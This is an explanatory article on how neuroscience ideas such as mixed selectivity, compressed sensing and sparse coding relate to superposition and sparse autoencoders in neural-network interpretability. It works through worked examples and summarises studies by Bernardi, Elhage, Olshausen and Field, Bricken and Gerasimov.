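High dimensionality lets a readout learn any rule, but what the readout learns may not apply to a new situation, so the highest possible dimensionality isn't always best for a brain. Suppose every combination of picture and light produced its own unrelated pattern of activity. A readout that had learned to tell red light from blue when the picture was a star would do no better than chance when the picture was a circle.

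The earlier example shows how much mixing is too much. Suppose the third cell outputs *g* × *ab*, where *g* is the strength of the mixing, and we train a readout to tell the light's colour from stars alone. A boundary halfway between the two star points gives the second cell a weight of 1 and the third a weight of *g*, with a threshold of (1 + *g*²)/2. A circle under blue light gives a sum of 1, because the third cell is silent.

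If *g* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.625 and the readout classifies circles correctly without having trained on them. A readout can still compute XOR with a weight of −4 on the third cell, though this larger weight makes noise in that cell matter more. If *g* is 2, the threshold is 2.5 and the readout mistakes blue light for red whenever the picture is a circle. Mild mixing thus allows both flexibility and generalization, while strong mixing allows only flexibility.

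In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) looked for this compromise in monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. Correct choices earned a reward for only two of the images. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image reversed without warning, so there were two sets of rules, which served as the contexts. After a switch, the monkeys did better than chance on the remaining images once they had experienced one or a few of them, so they evidently inferred the new context rather than relearning each image.

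The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to context, reward and action, and most of the others have no obvious meaning. A linear decoder's average accuracy across all 35 divisions measures how flexible the code is.

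To measure generalization, Bernardi and colleagues trained a decoder for each division on some conditions and tested it on conditions left out of training. They called the score cross-condition generalization performance, and considered a variable *abstract* if its score was significantly better than randomly placed points would give. An ordinary decoding test holds back some trials but trains on all the conditions, so a decoder can pass by learning each condition separately.

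Just before an image appeared, most of the 35 divisions could be decoded in all three areas, with average accuracies of 0.70 to 0.75 (guessing would give 0.5), but very few were abstract. Context and the previous trial's reward were abstract in all three areas. The previous action was abstract in the two prefrontal areas but only decodable in the hippocampus. The researchers also simulated a perfectly orderly geometry, a box with one dimension for each of the three variables, and adjusted it to generalize as well as the real data. Significantly fewer of the other divisions could be decoded from it. The real code therefore lay between the two extremes, like the example with *g* = 0.5.

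The geometry also changed within each trial. After an image appeared, a decoder could read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 0.9 accuracy, but it did no better than chance on unseen conditions. Perhaps the area was mixing context with the image to choose an action, as the XOR example would require, though the decision happened too quickly for the researchers to check. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2024) describes a similar progression in a task where monkeys compared two numbers. Detailed information about the numbers and their order gave way to a low-dimensional "same or different" signal that generalized to new pairs.

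On error trials, generalization for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each prefrontal area, while ordinary decoding did not fall significantly. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the drops in ordinary decoding were 0.05 to 0.07, about the same size as those in prefrontal generalization, but the estimates were much noisier. Like the 2013 result, it is also a correlation. The monkeys had met all eight conditions many times, so the held-back ones were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a monkey could in principle switch contexts correctly by memorising sequences of trials, without an abstract code for context.

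They repeated the analysis on a small artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. All 35 ways of dividing the eight digits into two groups of four could be decoded from the network's last hidden layer with close to perfect accuracy. Only the two that the network had learned to report passed the generalization test. A researcher trying to identify the network's task by ordinary decoding would have found 35 equally good candidates.

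### What interpretability researchers cite

Some interpretability work has adopted these tests directly. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses eight conditions and the same 35 divisions. For each division, it trains a decoder on three of the four conditions on each side and tests it on the remaining two. It also uses Bernardi and colleagues' *parallelism score*, which measures whether changing one variable moves the activity in the same direction regardless of the other variables' values. In the example above, switching the light from red to blue moves the activity by (0, 1, 0) for a circle and by (0, 1, *g*) for a star. The cosine of the angle between these movements is 0.89 when *g* is 0.5 and 0.45 when *g* is 2. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) applies a version of the score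 to language models' representations of everyday concepts.

Bernardi and colleagues pointed out that language researchers had already found such parallel directions in word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. There, the step from "king" to "queen" matches the step from "man" to "woman". Steering a model by adding the same vector in every situation also requires parallel directions. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) offers evidence that they help a network handle new combinations. Networks pretrained on the elements of a task had more parallel representations and generalized excellently. The pretraining might have helped in other ways too, so this doesn't show that the geometry caused the improvement.

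Other papers draw a more general lesson from the neuroscience. Hu and colleagues cite Georgopoulos for the historical shift from studying single cells to studying populations, and Rigotti to warn that studying units one at a time can miss how a network is organised. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites work on nonlinear mixed selectivity for the benefits of high-dimensional codes, and suggests that interpretability researchers ask what a network gains from units with several meanings.

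*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) goes further and says that mixed selectivity is the neuroscientists' name for polysemanticity. But it defines polysemantic neurons as those that respond to *unrelated* features, whereas Rigotti's cells combined the objects, order and rules of a single task. The comparison also blurs the difference between linear and nonlinear mixing. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that rotating a layer's activation space can make its units polysemantic even if the features' directions stay at right angles to one another. Such units mix their features only linearly, and no amount of linear mixing would let a linear readout compute XOR.

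## Is superposition in artificial networks the same as mixed selectivity in brains?

Superposition and mixed selectivity are different, though both produce neurons that respond to several things. Superposition packs features into fewer dimensions than there are features, while nonlinear mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over more dimensions than are needed to represent them. A rotated layer mixes its features only linearly, so it neither packs them into fewer dimensions nor spreads them over more.

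### Storing more features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. They generated the data themselves, so they knew exactly what the features were, which nobody knows for a real model.

Each input *x* is a list of *n* features. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers. To rebuild the input, it multiplies *h* by the same matrix transposed, adds a constant *b* for each feature (the bias) and replaces negative results with zero, a step called ReLU:

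*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is an arrow in the hidden space that represents one feature. The entries of *W*ᵀ*W* are the overlaps between these arrows, and two arrows at right angles have an overlap of zero. Training reduces the loss

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, so mistakes about important features cost more.

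The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden number. The network could use that number for the first feature and output a constant for the second. Or it could represent both features by setting *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only the first feature is active, at 0.6, then *h* is 0.6 and the outputs are ReLU(0.6) = 0.6 and ReLU(−0.6) = 0, both correct. If both features are active at 0.6, then *h* is 0 and the network wrongly outputs 0 for both.

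The better option depends on *p* = 1 − *S*, the chance that a feature is active. For equally important features, the average loss is *p*²/3 with sharing and *p*/3 − *p*²/4 with dedicating, which uses the best constant guess for the other feature. When both features are always active, the loss is 0.33 with sharing and 0.08 with dedicating. When each is active a tenth of the time, the loss is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 with dedicating. The two losses are equal at *p* = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance, compared such solutions algebraically and in trained networks, and found that the best solution changes abruptly.

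Sharing depends on the ReLU. Without it, the second output in the example would be −0.6 instead of 0. A purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

The same thing happens in larger networks. One had five hidden dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network stored the five most important at right angles to each other and did not store the rest. As sparsity rose, it began to store less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and eventually even the most important features shared dimensions with others.

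### Five features in two dimensions

When five equally important features share two dimensions and each is active 5 per cent of the time, their arrows form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Non-neighbouring arrows are 144 degrees apart and overlap by about −0.81.

In this example, the features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, and only A is active, with a value of 1. With arrows of length 1, the five sums before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative sums, but B and E still appear slightly active. A bias of −0.31 would remove those too, but would also reduce A to 0.69. The network can compensate by making each arrow about 20 per cent longer, which increases every sum by a factor of 1.45. With a bias of −0.45, A is then 1 and its neighbours are 0.

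The following table gives the outputs for these longer arrows and this bias:

| Active features | A′ | B′ | C′ | D′ | E′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A at 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B at 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C at 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the drawback of the bias, which shrinks weak signals as well as interference. The trained networks had only a slight negative bias, so some interference remained.

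The last row is much worse, because the network misses both active features and outputs an inactive one. A better decoder wouldn't help, because the arrows for A and C add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along B. The hidden layer is in the same state as if B alone were active at 0.62. But if each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of inputs with any active feature have only one, so B is usually the right guess.

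Features in real data are not independent, and the arrangement of arrows in the toy networks depended on which features occurred together. Features that tended to occur together had arrows at right angles if there was room. Features that never occurred together tended to have opposing arrows, where interference does the least harm.

Elhage and colleagues also found triangles, tetrahedra and other tidy shapes. They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with

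*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²,

where *W*ᵢ is the feature's arrow and *Ŵ*ᵢ the same arrow scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, one in an opposite pair ½, and one in a pentagon ⅖. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model. They were more confident that superposition itself would occur in real networks.

They also showed that a network can compute with superposed features as well as store them. An absolute value takes two ReLU units, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 units can compute exact absolute values for 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, a 40-unit network learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features.

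### Compressed sensing and the superposition catastrophe

Mathematicians had already worked out when such compression is possible. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from a much smaller number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the whole list. This is possible if few of the numbers are nonzero. For a list of *n* numbers with at most *k* nonzero, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*).

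In the toy model, however, the number of features per dimension stays the same as features are added, because each feature has a fixed chance of being active. Doubling the number of features doubles the number active at once, so the network needs twice as many dimensions. Sparsity does raise the number per dimension, and by the same formula a dimension can hold nearly seven times as many features if each is active once in a thousand inputs instead of once in a hundred. These are upper limits, because compressed sensing solves an optimisation problem for every signal, while the toy network has only one layer to decode with.

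Neuroscientists were using compressed sensing well before 2022. Ganguli and Sompolinsky applied it to memory in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, treating a network's current activity as a set of compressed measurements of its past inputs. Their review, *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality in neuronal information processing and data analysis* (2012), covers both how brains handle high-dimensional activity and how neuroscientists can learn from limited recordings of it. One hypothesis is that a brain area with many cells compresses its signals to send them along fewer fibres. The retina has such a shortage of fibres, since its light-sensitive cells greatly outnumber the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve.

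An older line of work treats superposition as a danger. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with sixteen items, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. Sixteen neurons could each stand for one item, such as a red triangle. Eight would be enough if there were one for each shape and one for each colour. Four could also represent all sixteen items, using a different on-off pattern for each.

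Now suppose a red triangle and a blue square appear together. If the four-neuron code represents them as 0011 and 0101, the combined activity is 0111, which is the code for some third item. In the eight-neuron code, the neurons for red, blue, triangle and square are all active, but they would also be active for a red square and a blue triangle. Only the sixteen-neuron code is unambiguous.

The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg drew attention to this kind of ambiguity in the 1980s as the "superposition catastrophe". The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers later argued that networks learn highly selective units to avoid it. He and his colleagues found such units in networks that had to hold several words in short-term memory at once. The toy models fit his argument rather well. When many features were active at once, hidden layers with their own ReLU represented single features with single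 units.

In their 2022 paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues credit earlier work on polysemantic neurons and a suggestion by Arora and colleagues that the vector for an ambiguous word may be the sum of the vectors for its meanings. They describe compressed sensing and neuroscientists' distributed and population codes as very closely related to superposition, and they cite the review by Ganguli and Sompolinsky. However, the original article's 57 references include nothing by von der Malsburg or Bowers, and nothing from Rigotti and Fusi's work on mixed selectivity. They write that the neuroscience they had encountered did not treat the chance of features occurring together as a central concept, although the superposition catastrophe is about that. In a footnote, they mention the related problem of which colour goes with which shape, but set it aside. So compressed sensing is a documented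 source of the paper, while the superposition catastrophe and mixed selectivity are only parallels.

### Three reasons a unit can have several meanings

A "red triangle" neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity because it responds to a combination of colour and shape. Neurons like it prevent the confusion in the example, whereas a superposed code would make the confusion worse. Yet an experimenter who tested a neuron from either code with a few shapes and colours might report only that it responds to both features.

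Three different causes can produce this result. They are easiest to compare with just two variables, such as the picture and light from the monkey example, where *a* is 1 for a star and *b* is 1 for blue light:

| Cause | Example of a population | Dimensions used | What a readout can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* | 2 | Both variables, exactly |
| Superposition | *a* − *b* | 1 | Either variable, unless both are 1 |
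| Nonlinear mixing | *a*, *b* and *ab* | 3 | Both variables, and also XOR |

Rotation alone can make units polysemantic, but it can also occur with superposition, because rotating the whole pentagon doesn't change the toy network's output. The term "distributed representation" is often used both for spreading features over many units and for storing more features than there are units, without distinguishing the two. An informal May 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* distinguishes two competing strategies covered by the term, composition and superposition.

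Testing a unit on all four combinations can reveal nonlinear mixing, but it can't rule out superposition. If the unit that codes *a* − *b* has a ReLU, it responds to a star under red light and is silent for the other three combinations. By the neuroscientists' definition it has nonlinear mixed selectivity, even though its role is to let the network represent features with fewer units.

Measurements of the whole population are more informative. If some rotation gives every feature its own axis, rotation explains the mixed responses. If the activity fills more dimensions than the variables would need on their own, and a linear readout can learn rules such as XOR, the population mixes its variables nonlinearly. Under superposition, a readout should work well when only one feature is active and get worse as more become active, especially if their directions overlap. An ordinary decoding test,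 which scores one variable at a time, could easily miss this decline.

All these tests require the researcher to decide what counts as a feature. If "star under blue light" is a feature, a cell that codes *ab* is a pure detector of it. If every such combination is a feature, a population that looked high-dimensional may have too few dimensions for its features. The experimenter chooses the variables in a laboratory task, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model. Elhage and colleagues left finding a statistical test for superposition as an open question.

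### Interference in a trained language model

The original evidence for superposition in real networks was indirect. Elhage's group pointed out that polysemantic units exist, but rotation could also explain this. They also noted that InceptionV1 has more of these units in its later layers. This fits their theory better, because later layers detect more specific features, which are rarer, and the theory predicts more superposition when features are rare.

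More recently, researchers have looked for superposition in the connections between features. In the toy model, each entry of *W*ᵀ*W* is the effective weight from an input feature to an output feature. Ideally, a feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to all others. The pentagon's weights of 0.31 and −0.81 are by-products of fitting five features into two dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such by-products interference weights. They could mislead even a researcher who had correctly identified every feature, because two unrelated features may still have a strong connection.

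The researchers trained two toy networks from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a researcher couldn't remove the interference just by discarding small weights. The researchers describe their results as very preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

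In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a network trained on real text. Their model has one layer and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and all its information passes through a list of 256 numbers. They calculated the direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs, which turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights.

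The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. In practice its effect is tiny because other parts of the model override it. A researcher who interpreted the circuit by ranking its weights by size would have put this one first.

To find out how common such weights are, Turner's group estimated how much each one changes the model's output, then removed weights, starting with those that had the least effect. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01, in a model whose training loss was about 3.3. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage. But the weights left by the first method were not all useful, since helpful and harmful ones were mixed together among those with moderate effects.

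The procedure also left a complicated model. In a random sample of the weights, 47.6 per cent lowered the loss on average. The researchers estimated that 2.4 per cent of the weights would keep 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser description.

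This is good evidence of superposition in a trained language model, though a very small one. The "IN" example doesn't depend on a method of finding features, because both ends of the connection are tokens. The 4,096 tokens can't all have directions at right angles in a space of 256 dimensions. But tokens are ideal candidates for superposition, since exactly one occurs at each position in a text. More abstract features may occur together much more often, and we can't tell from tokens alone how a large model stores those.

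### What would count as superposition in a brain?

The best-known recordings of mixed selectivity can't show whether it is the same as superposition. Rigotti's group recorded many more neurons than the task had conditions, so the cells could represent every condition separately. The monkeys also experienced only one condition at a time, so the experiment could not reveal interference between conditions. The group reported near-maximal dimensionality, which is evidence of expansion, but only for the handful of variables they had chosen. The same cells might superpose thousands of other features that the task never involved.

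Finding more features than recorded neurons wouldn't settle whether the brain uses superposition, because unrecorded neurons might supply the missing dimensions. A better experiment would present several familiar stimuli together and test whether the errors in decoding them follow the overlaps between the neural responses to each stimulus alone. It would need many stimuli, recordings from a large share of the relevant neurons, and a way to separate interference from the effects of attention and noise.

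A brain might also combine compression with nonlinear mixed selectivity. Pitkow (2012) showed in *Compressive neural representation of sparse, high-dimensional probabilities* how neurons could compress a sparse probability distribution exponentially. In his scheme, the compressed measurements are averages of nonlinear functions of the variables. A neuroscientist who recorded from such cells would find nonlinear mixed selectivity in a population whose purpose was compression.

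## How did sparse coding become the sparse autoencoder, and how well does it work?

Superposition gives researchers a reason to look for more features than a layer has units, but no way to find them. If each activation is the sum of a few arrows from a large unknown set, researchers must work out both the arrows and the amount of each from the activations alone. In 1996, two psychologists at Cornell University published a method for this kind of problem, which they applied to photographs. The method is called sparse coding, and the learned set of elements is called a dictionary.

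### A dictionary for photographs

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light that drives it. Like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded, each simple cell responds best to a particular angle. It also responds to only a small part of the visual field and to detail of a particular size. Other researchers had trained algorithms on photographs to try to produce similar receptive fields, but none had produced a full set with all three properties.

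Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have a sparse structure, so that a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any one of them. They treated each small patch of a photograph as a sum of elements φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient *a*ᵢ. The elements are the same for every patch, but the coefficients differ. Their algorithm minimises

cost = Σ (*I* − Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ/σ),

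where *I* is the patch, the first sum runs over its pixels, and σ is a scaling constant. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises active coefficients, and λ sets how much this penalty counts. For *S* they tried three functions, including |*x*| and log(1 + *x*²), and got similar results with each.

To see what the penalty does, suppose the elements are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart so that they add up to zero. The signal is three times the second arrow. The code (0, 3, 0) rebuilds it exactly, but so does (−1, 2, −1), because subtracting the first and third arrows is the same as adding the second. Adding the same number to all three coefficients never changes the result, so there are infinitely many exact codes. The absolute values sum to 3 in the first code and 4 in the second, and no other exact code has a sum as low as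 3. A penalty on absolute values therefore favours the code with one active element. A penalty on squares would favour (−1, 2, −1), whose squares sum to 6, compared with 9 for the sparse code.

The penalty also distorts the answer slightly. With λ = 0.4 and σ = 1, the cost function is lowest when the second coefficient is 2.8 instead of 3, because lowering the coefficient to 2.8 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

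Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, called inference, the algorithm keeps the elements fixed and searches for the best coefficients for a patch. It adjusts each coefficient according to

rate of change of *a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ − Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ − (λ/σ) *S*′(*a*ᵢ/σ),

where *b*ᵢ is how well element *i* matches the patch and *C*ᵢⱼ is the overlap between elements *i* and *j*. An element that matches the patch becomes active, unless other active elements already account for the match. In the second step, the algorithm changes the elements a little to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches.

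Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known elements, some of which overlapped, and the algorithm recovered those elements. They then trained 192 elements, starting from random values, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most elements had become small edge-like patterns at various positions, angles and sizes. Principal components analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation, had instead produced patterns spread over the whole patch.

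Olshausen and Field mapped each element's responses with single spots of light, to compare them with physiologists' measurements. The learned fields were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Each element responded to spatial frequencies spanning 1.1 octaves on average, compared with about 1.5 in the cortex (an octave is a doubling of frequency). This is a reasonable match for an algorithm that had no information about the cortex, but it doesn't show that the cortex minimises the same quantity as the algorithm. Olshausen and Field noted that several other algorithms seemed capable of similar results. Later modellers doubted that real synapses could carry out the learning rule, which requires information about many distant neurons.

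*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) considered dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition. The elements of such a dictionary must overlap, and inference activates only those needed to represent a given image, so each element's response is not a purely linear function of the image. Olshausen and Field suggested that this might explain the weak nonlinearity that physiologists had found in simple cells.

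### Replacing the search with one step

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. The toy models of superposition were autoencoders that squeezed many features into a few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes the other way and expands a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version at Anthropic:

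*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

Here *x* is the list of activations, *f* the list of feature activations and *x̂* the reconstruction. *E* and *D* are the weights of the encoder and decoder, and *b* and *c* are biases. Each column of *D* is one arrow of the dictionary. The ReLU allows no negative values, so the sum of the *f*ᵢ is also the sum of their absolute values. The arrows must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every feature's activation and doubling the length of its arrow.

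The loss is essentially the function Olshausen and Field minimized. The difference is that the first equation replaces the search for coefficients with a single multiplication and a ReLU. Suppose the encoder has no biases and only measures how well each of the three arrows matches the input. If the input is three times the second arrow, the matches are −1.5, 3 and −1.5, and the ReLU turns these into the correct code, (0, 3, 0).

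Now suppose the first and second arrows are both active at 1. Because they point partly away from each other, each matches their sum at only 0.5, and the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). A search would correct this, since the overlap terms *C*ᵢⱼ would raise both coefficients to 1. Doubling the encoder's weights would also fix this case, but it would turn the 3 in the previous example into 6. Training can find a good compromise, but no fixed weights and biases would get all such cases right.

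Bricken and colleagues accepted this loss of accuracy for two reasons. An SAE can easily train on billions of activations, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They also worried that a search might be "too strong", meaning that it could recover features that the model itself can't access. A language model's layers, like the encoder, don't solve an optimisation problem for every input. The precaution seems sensible, though several layers in a row might extract more than a single encoder can.

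### From word vectors to language models

Sparse coding's route from the visual cortex to language models is fairly well documented. As Bricken and colleagues recount, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) and Arora and colleagues (2018) applied sparse coding to word embeddings. Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for the same purpose. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, though their dictionary had fewer elements than the activations had dimensions.

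"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) then recommended dictionary learning as a way to undo superposition. Later that year, Sharkey and colleagues trained an SAE with more features than dimensions on the activations of a small transformer. Cunningham, Smith and Huben partly replicated this work and extended it to a six-layer model. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published a full paper just before Anthropic published its own. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic credit Sharkey's group with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options.

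Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the problem that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address, and a 2007 paper by Lee and colleagues for bringing the sparsity constraint into deep networks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute the SAE to 2011 work by Ng and colleagues. This is therefore a case of borrowing from neuroscience, unlike the parallel with mixed selectivity, though most of the steps in between took place in machine learning.

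### What Anthropic found in a one-layer model

Before settling on SAEs, Anthropic's researchers tried to train language models without superposition by forcing activations to be sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one unit to be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the units still had several meanings.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has one on-off unit and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the unit responds only to the first feature, the model predicts the word after it perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three words. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to two of the features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the ambiguous unit gives better predictions. They concluded that changing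 the architecture would not give them a fully interpretable language model, so they would have to decompose models after training.

They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a transformer with a single layer of 512 units. The dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 features, and they focused on one with 4,096. One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this feature is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. No single unit responds specifically to Arabic script. The unit whose activity is most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

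The researchers also found that removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and that holding it at its maximum made the model produce Arabic after a list of English numerals. The SAE was trained only on the layer's activations, not on the model's output, so its training did not guarantee these effects.

They chose the Arabic feature partly because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically. To see whether it was typical, one of the paper's authors scored a random sample of features and units without knowing which were which. He judged how well an explanation fitted both weak and strong activations, because many units seem to have a single meaning when people examine only the strongest. A score above 8 meant that a feature or unit was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for units, meaning he could not guess what the typical unit represented.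 In an automated version, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation for each feature or unit, then used it to identify words that the feature or unit made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for units, where guessing would give 50.

These features still left out part of what the layer does. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. A dictionary of 131,072 features kept 94.5 per cent, but it had 256 features for every unit in the layer.

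Larger dictionaries also divided features into narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. Nobody had thought to look for the third, which made no sense until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found that they contained ordinary text. In a still larger dictionary, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

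In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. To change only this feature, they edited its value, computed the new reconstruction and added back the part of the original activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. SAEs then dominated mechanistic interpretability for about a year, while other researchers began to test whether the features represented what they appeared to represent.

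### Do larger dictionaries find the true features?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model has an ideal set of features, which small dictionaries summarize coarsely. If so, a larger dictionary should add missing features or divide broad ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using eight dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, one at a time.

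Adding features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so the dictionary had been missing information. Reconstruction tended to get worse when an added feature closely resembled an existing one, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. Some features resembled several existing ones, which suggested that they were combinations. The researchers then trained another SAE on the dictionary's arrows, and it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

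The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Suppose a model represents blue things and square things by two arrows of length 1 at right angles. An SAE can rebuild a blue square with both features active at 1, for a penalty of 2. Or it can use a single "blue square" feature that points halfway between them, with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so if the dictionary has room, training favours the combined feature. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may end up with nine combined features although the model uses only six simple ones.

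However, a combined feature might also be real. Bricken and colleagues consider a feature for "the" in texts about physics. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add their effects, favouring both words that follow "the" and words common in physics. A separate feature for the combination would let it predict physics nouns more sharply. They thought this at least partly explained the combined features. This is the same distinction as between linear and nonlinear mixing, and an SAE trained only on activations can't determine which of the two the model needs.

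Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to lead to one correct set of features and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

### Does training twice give the same features?

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order so that only the starting weights differed.

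A feature counted as found again if another dictionary had an arrow within about 46 degrees of it (a cosine of at least 0.7). A match this close is unlikely to be chance, because unrelated arrows in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. About half of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

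Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features, which more than made up for their being active less often. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings, or fragments of words, 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. So the features researchers are most likely to care about are also more likely to reappear after retraining.

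More data helped only up to a point. As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The type of SAE mattered too. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero, which avoids the shrinking effect of the penalty. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues compared these with the original type at similar levels of sparsity:

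| Type of SAE | Active features | Variation explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

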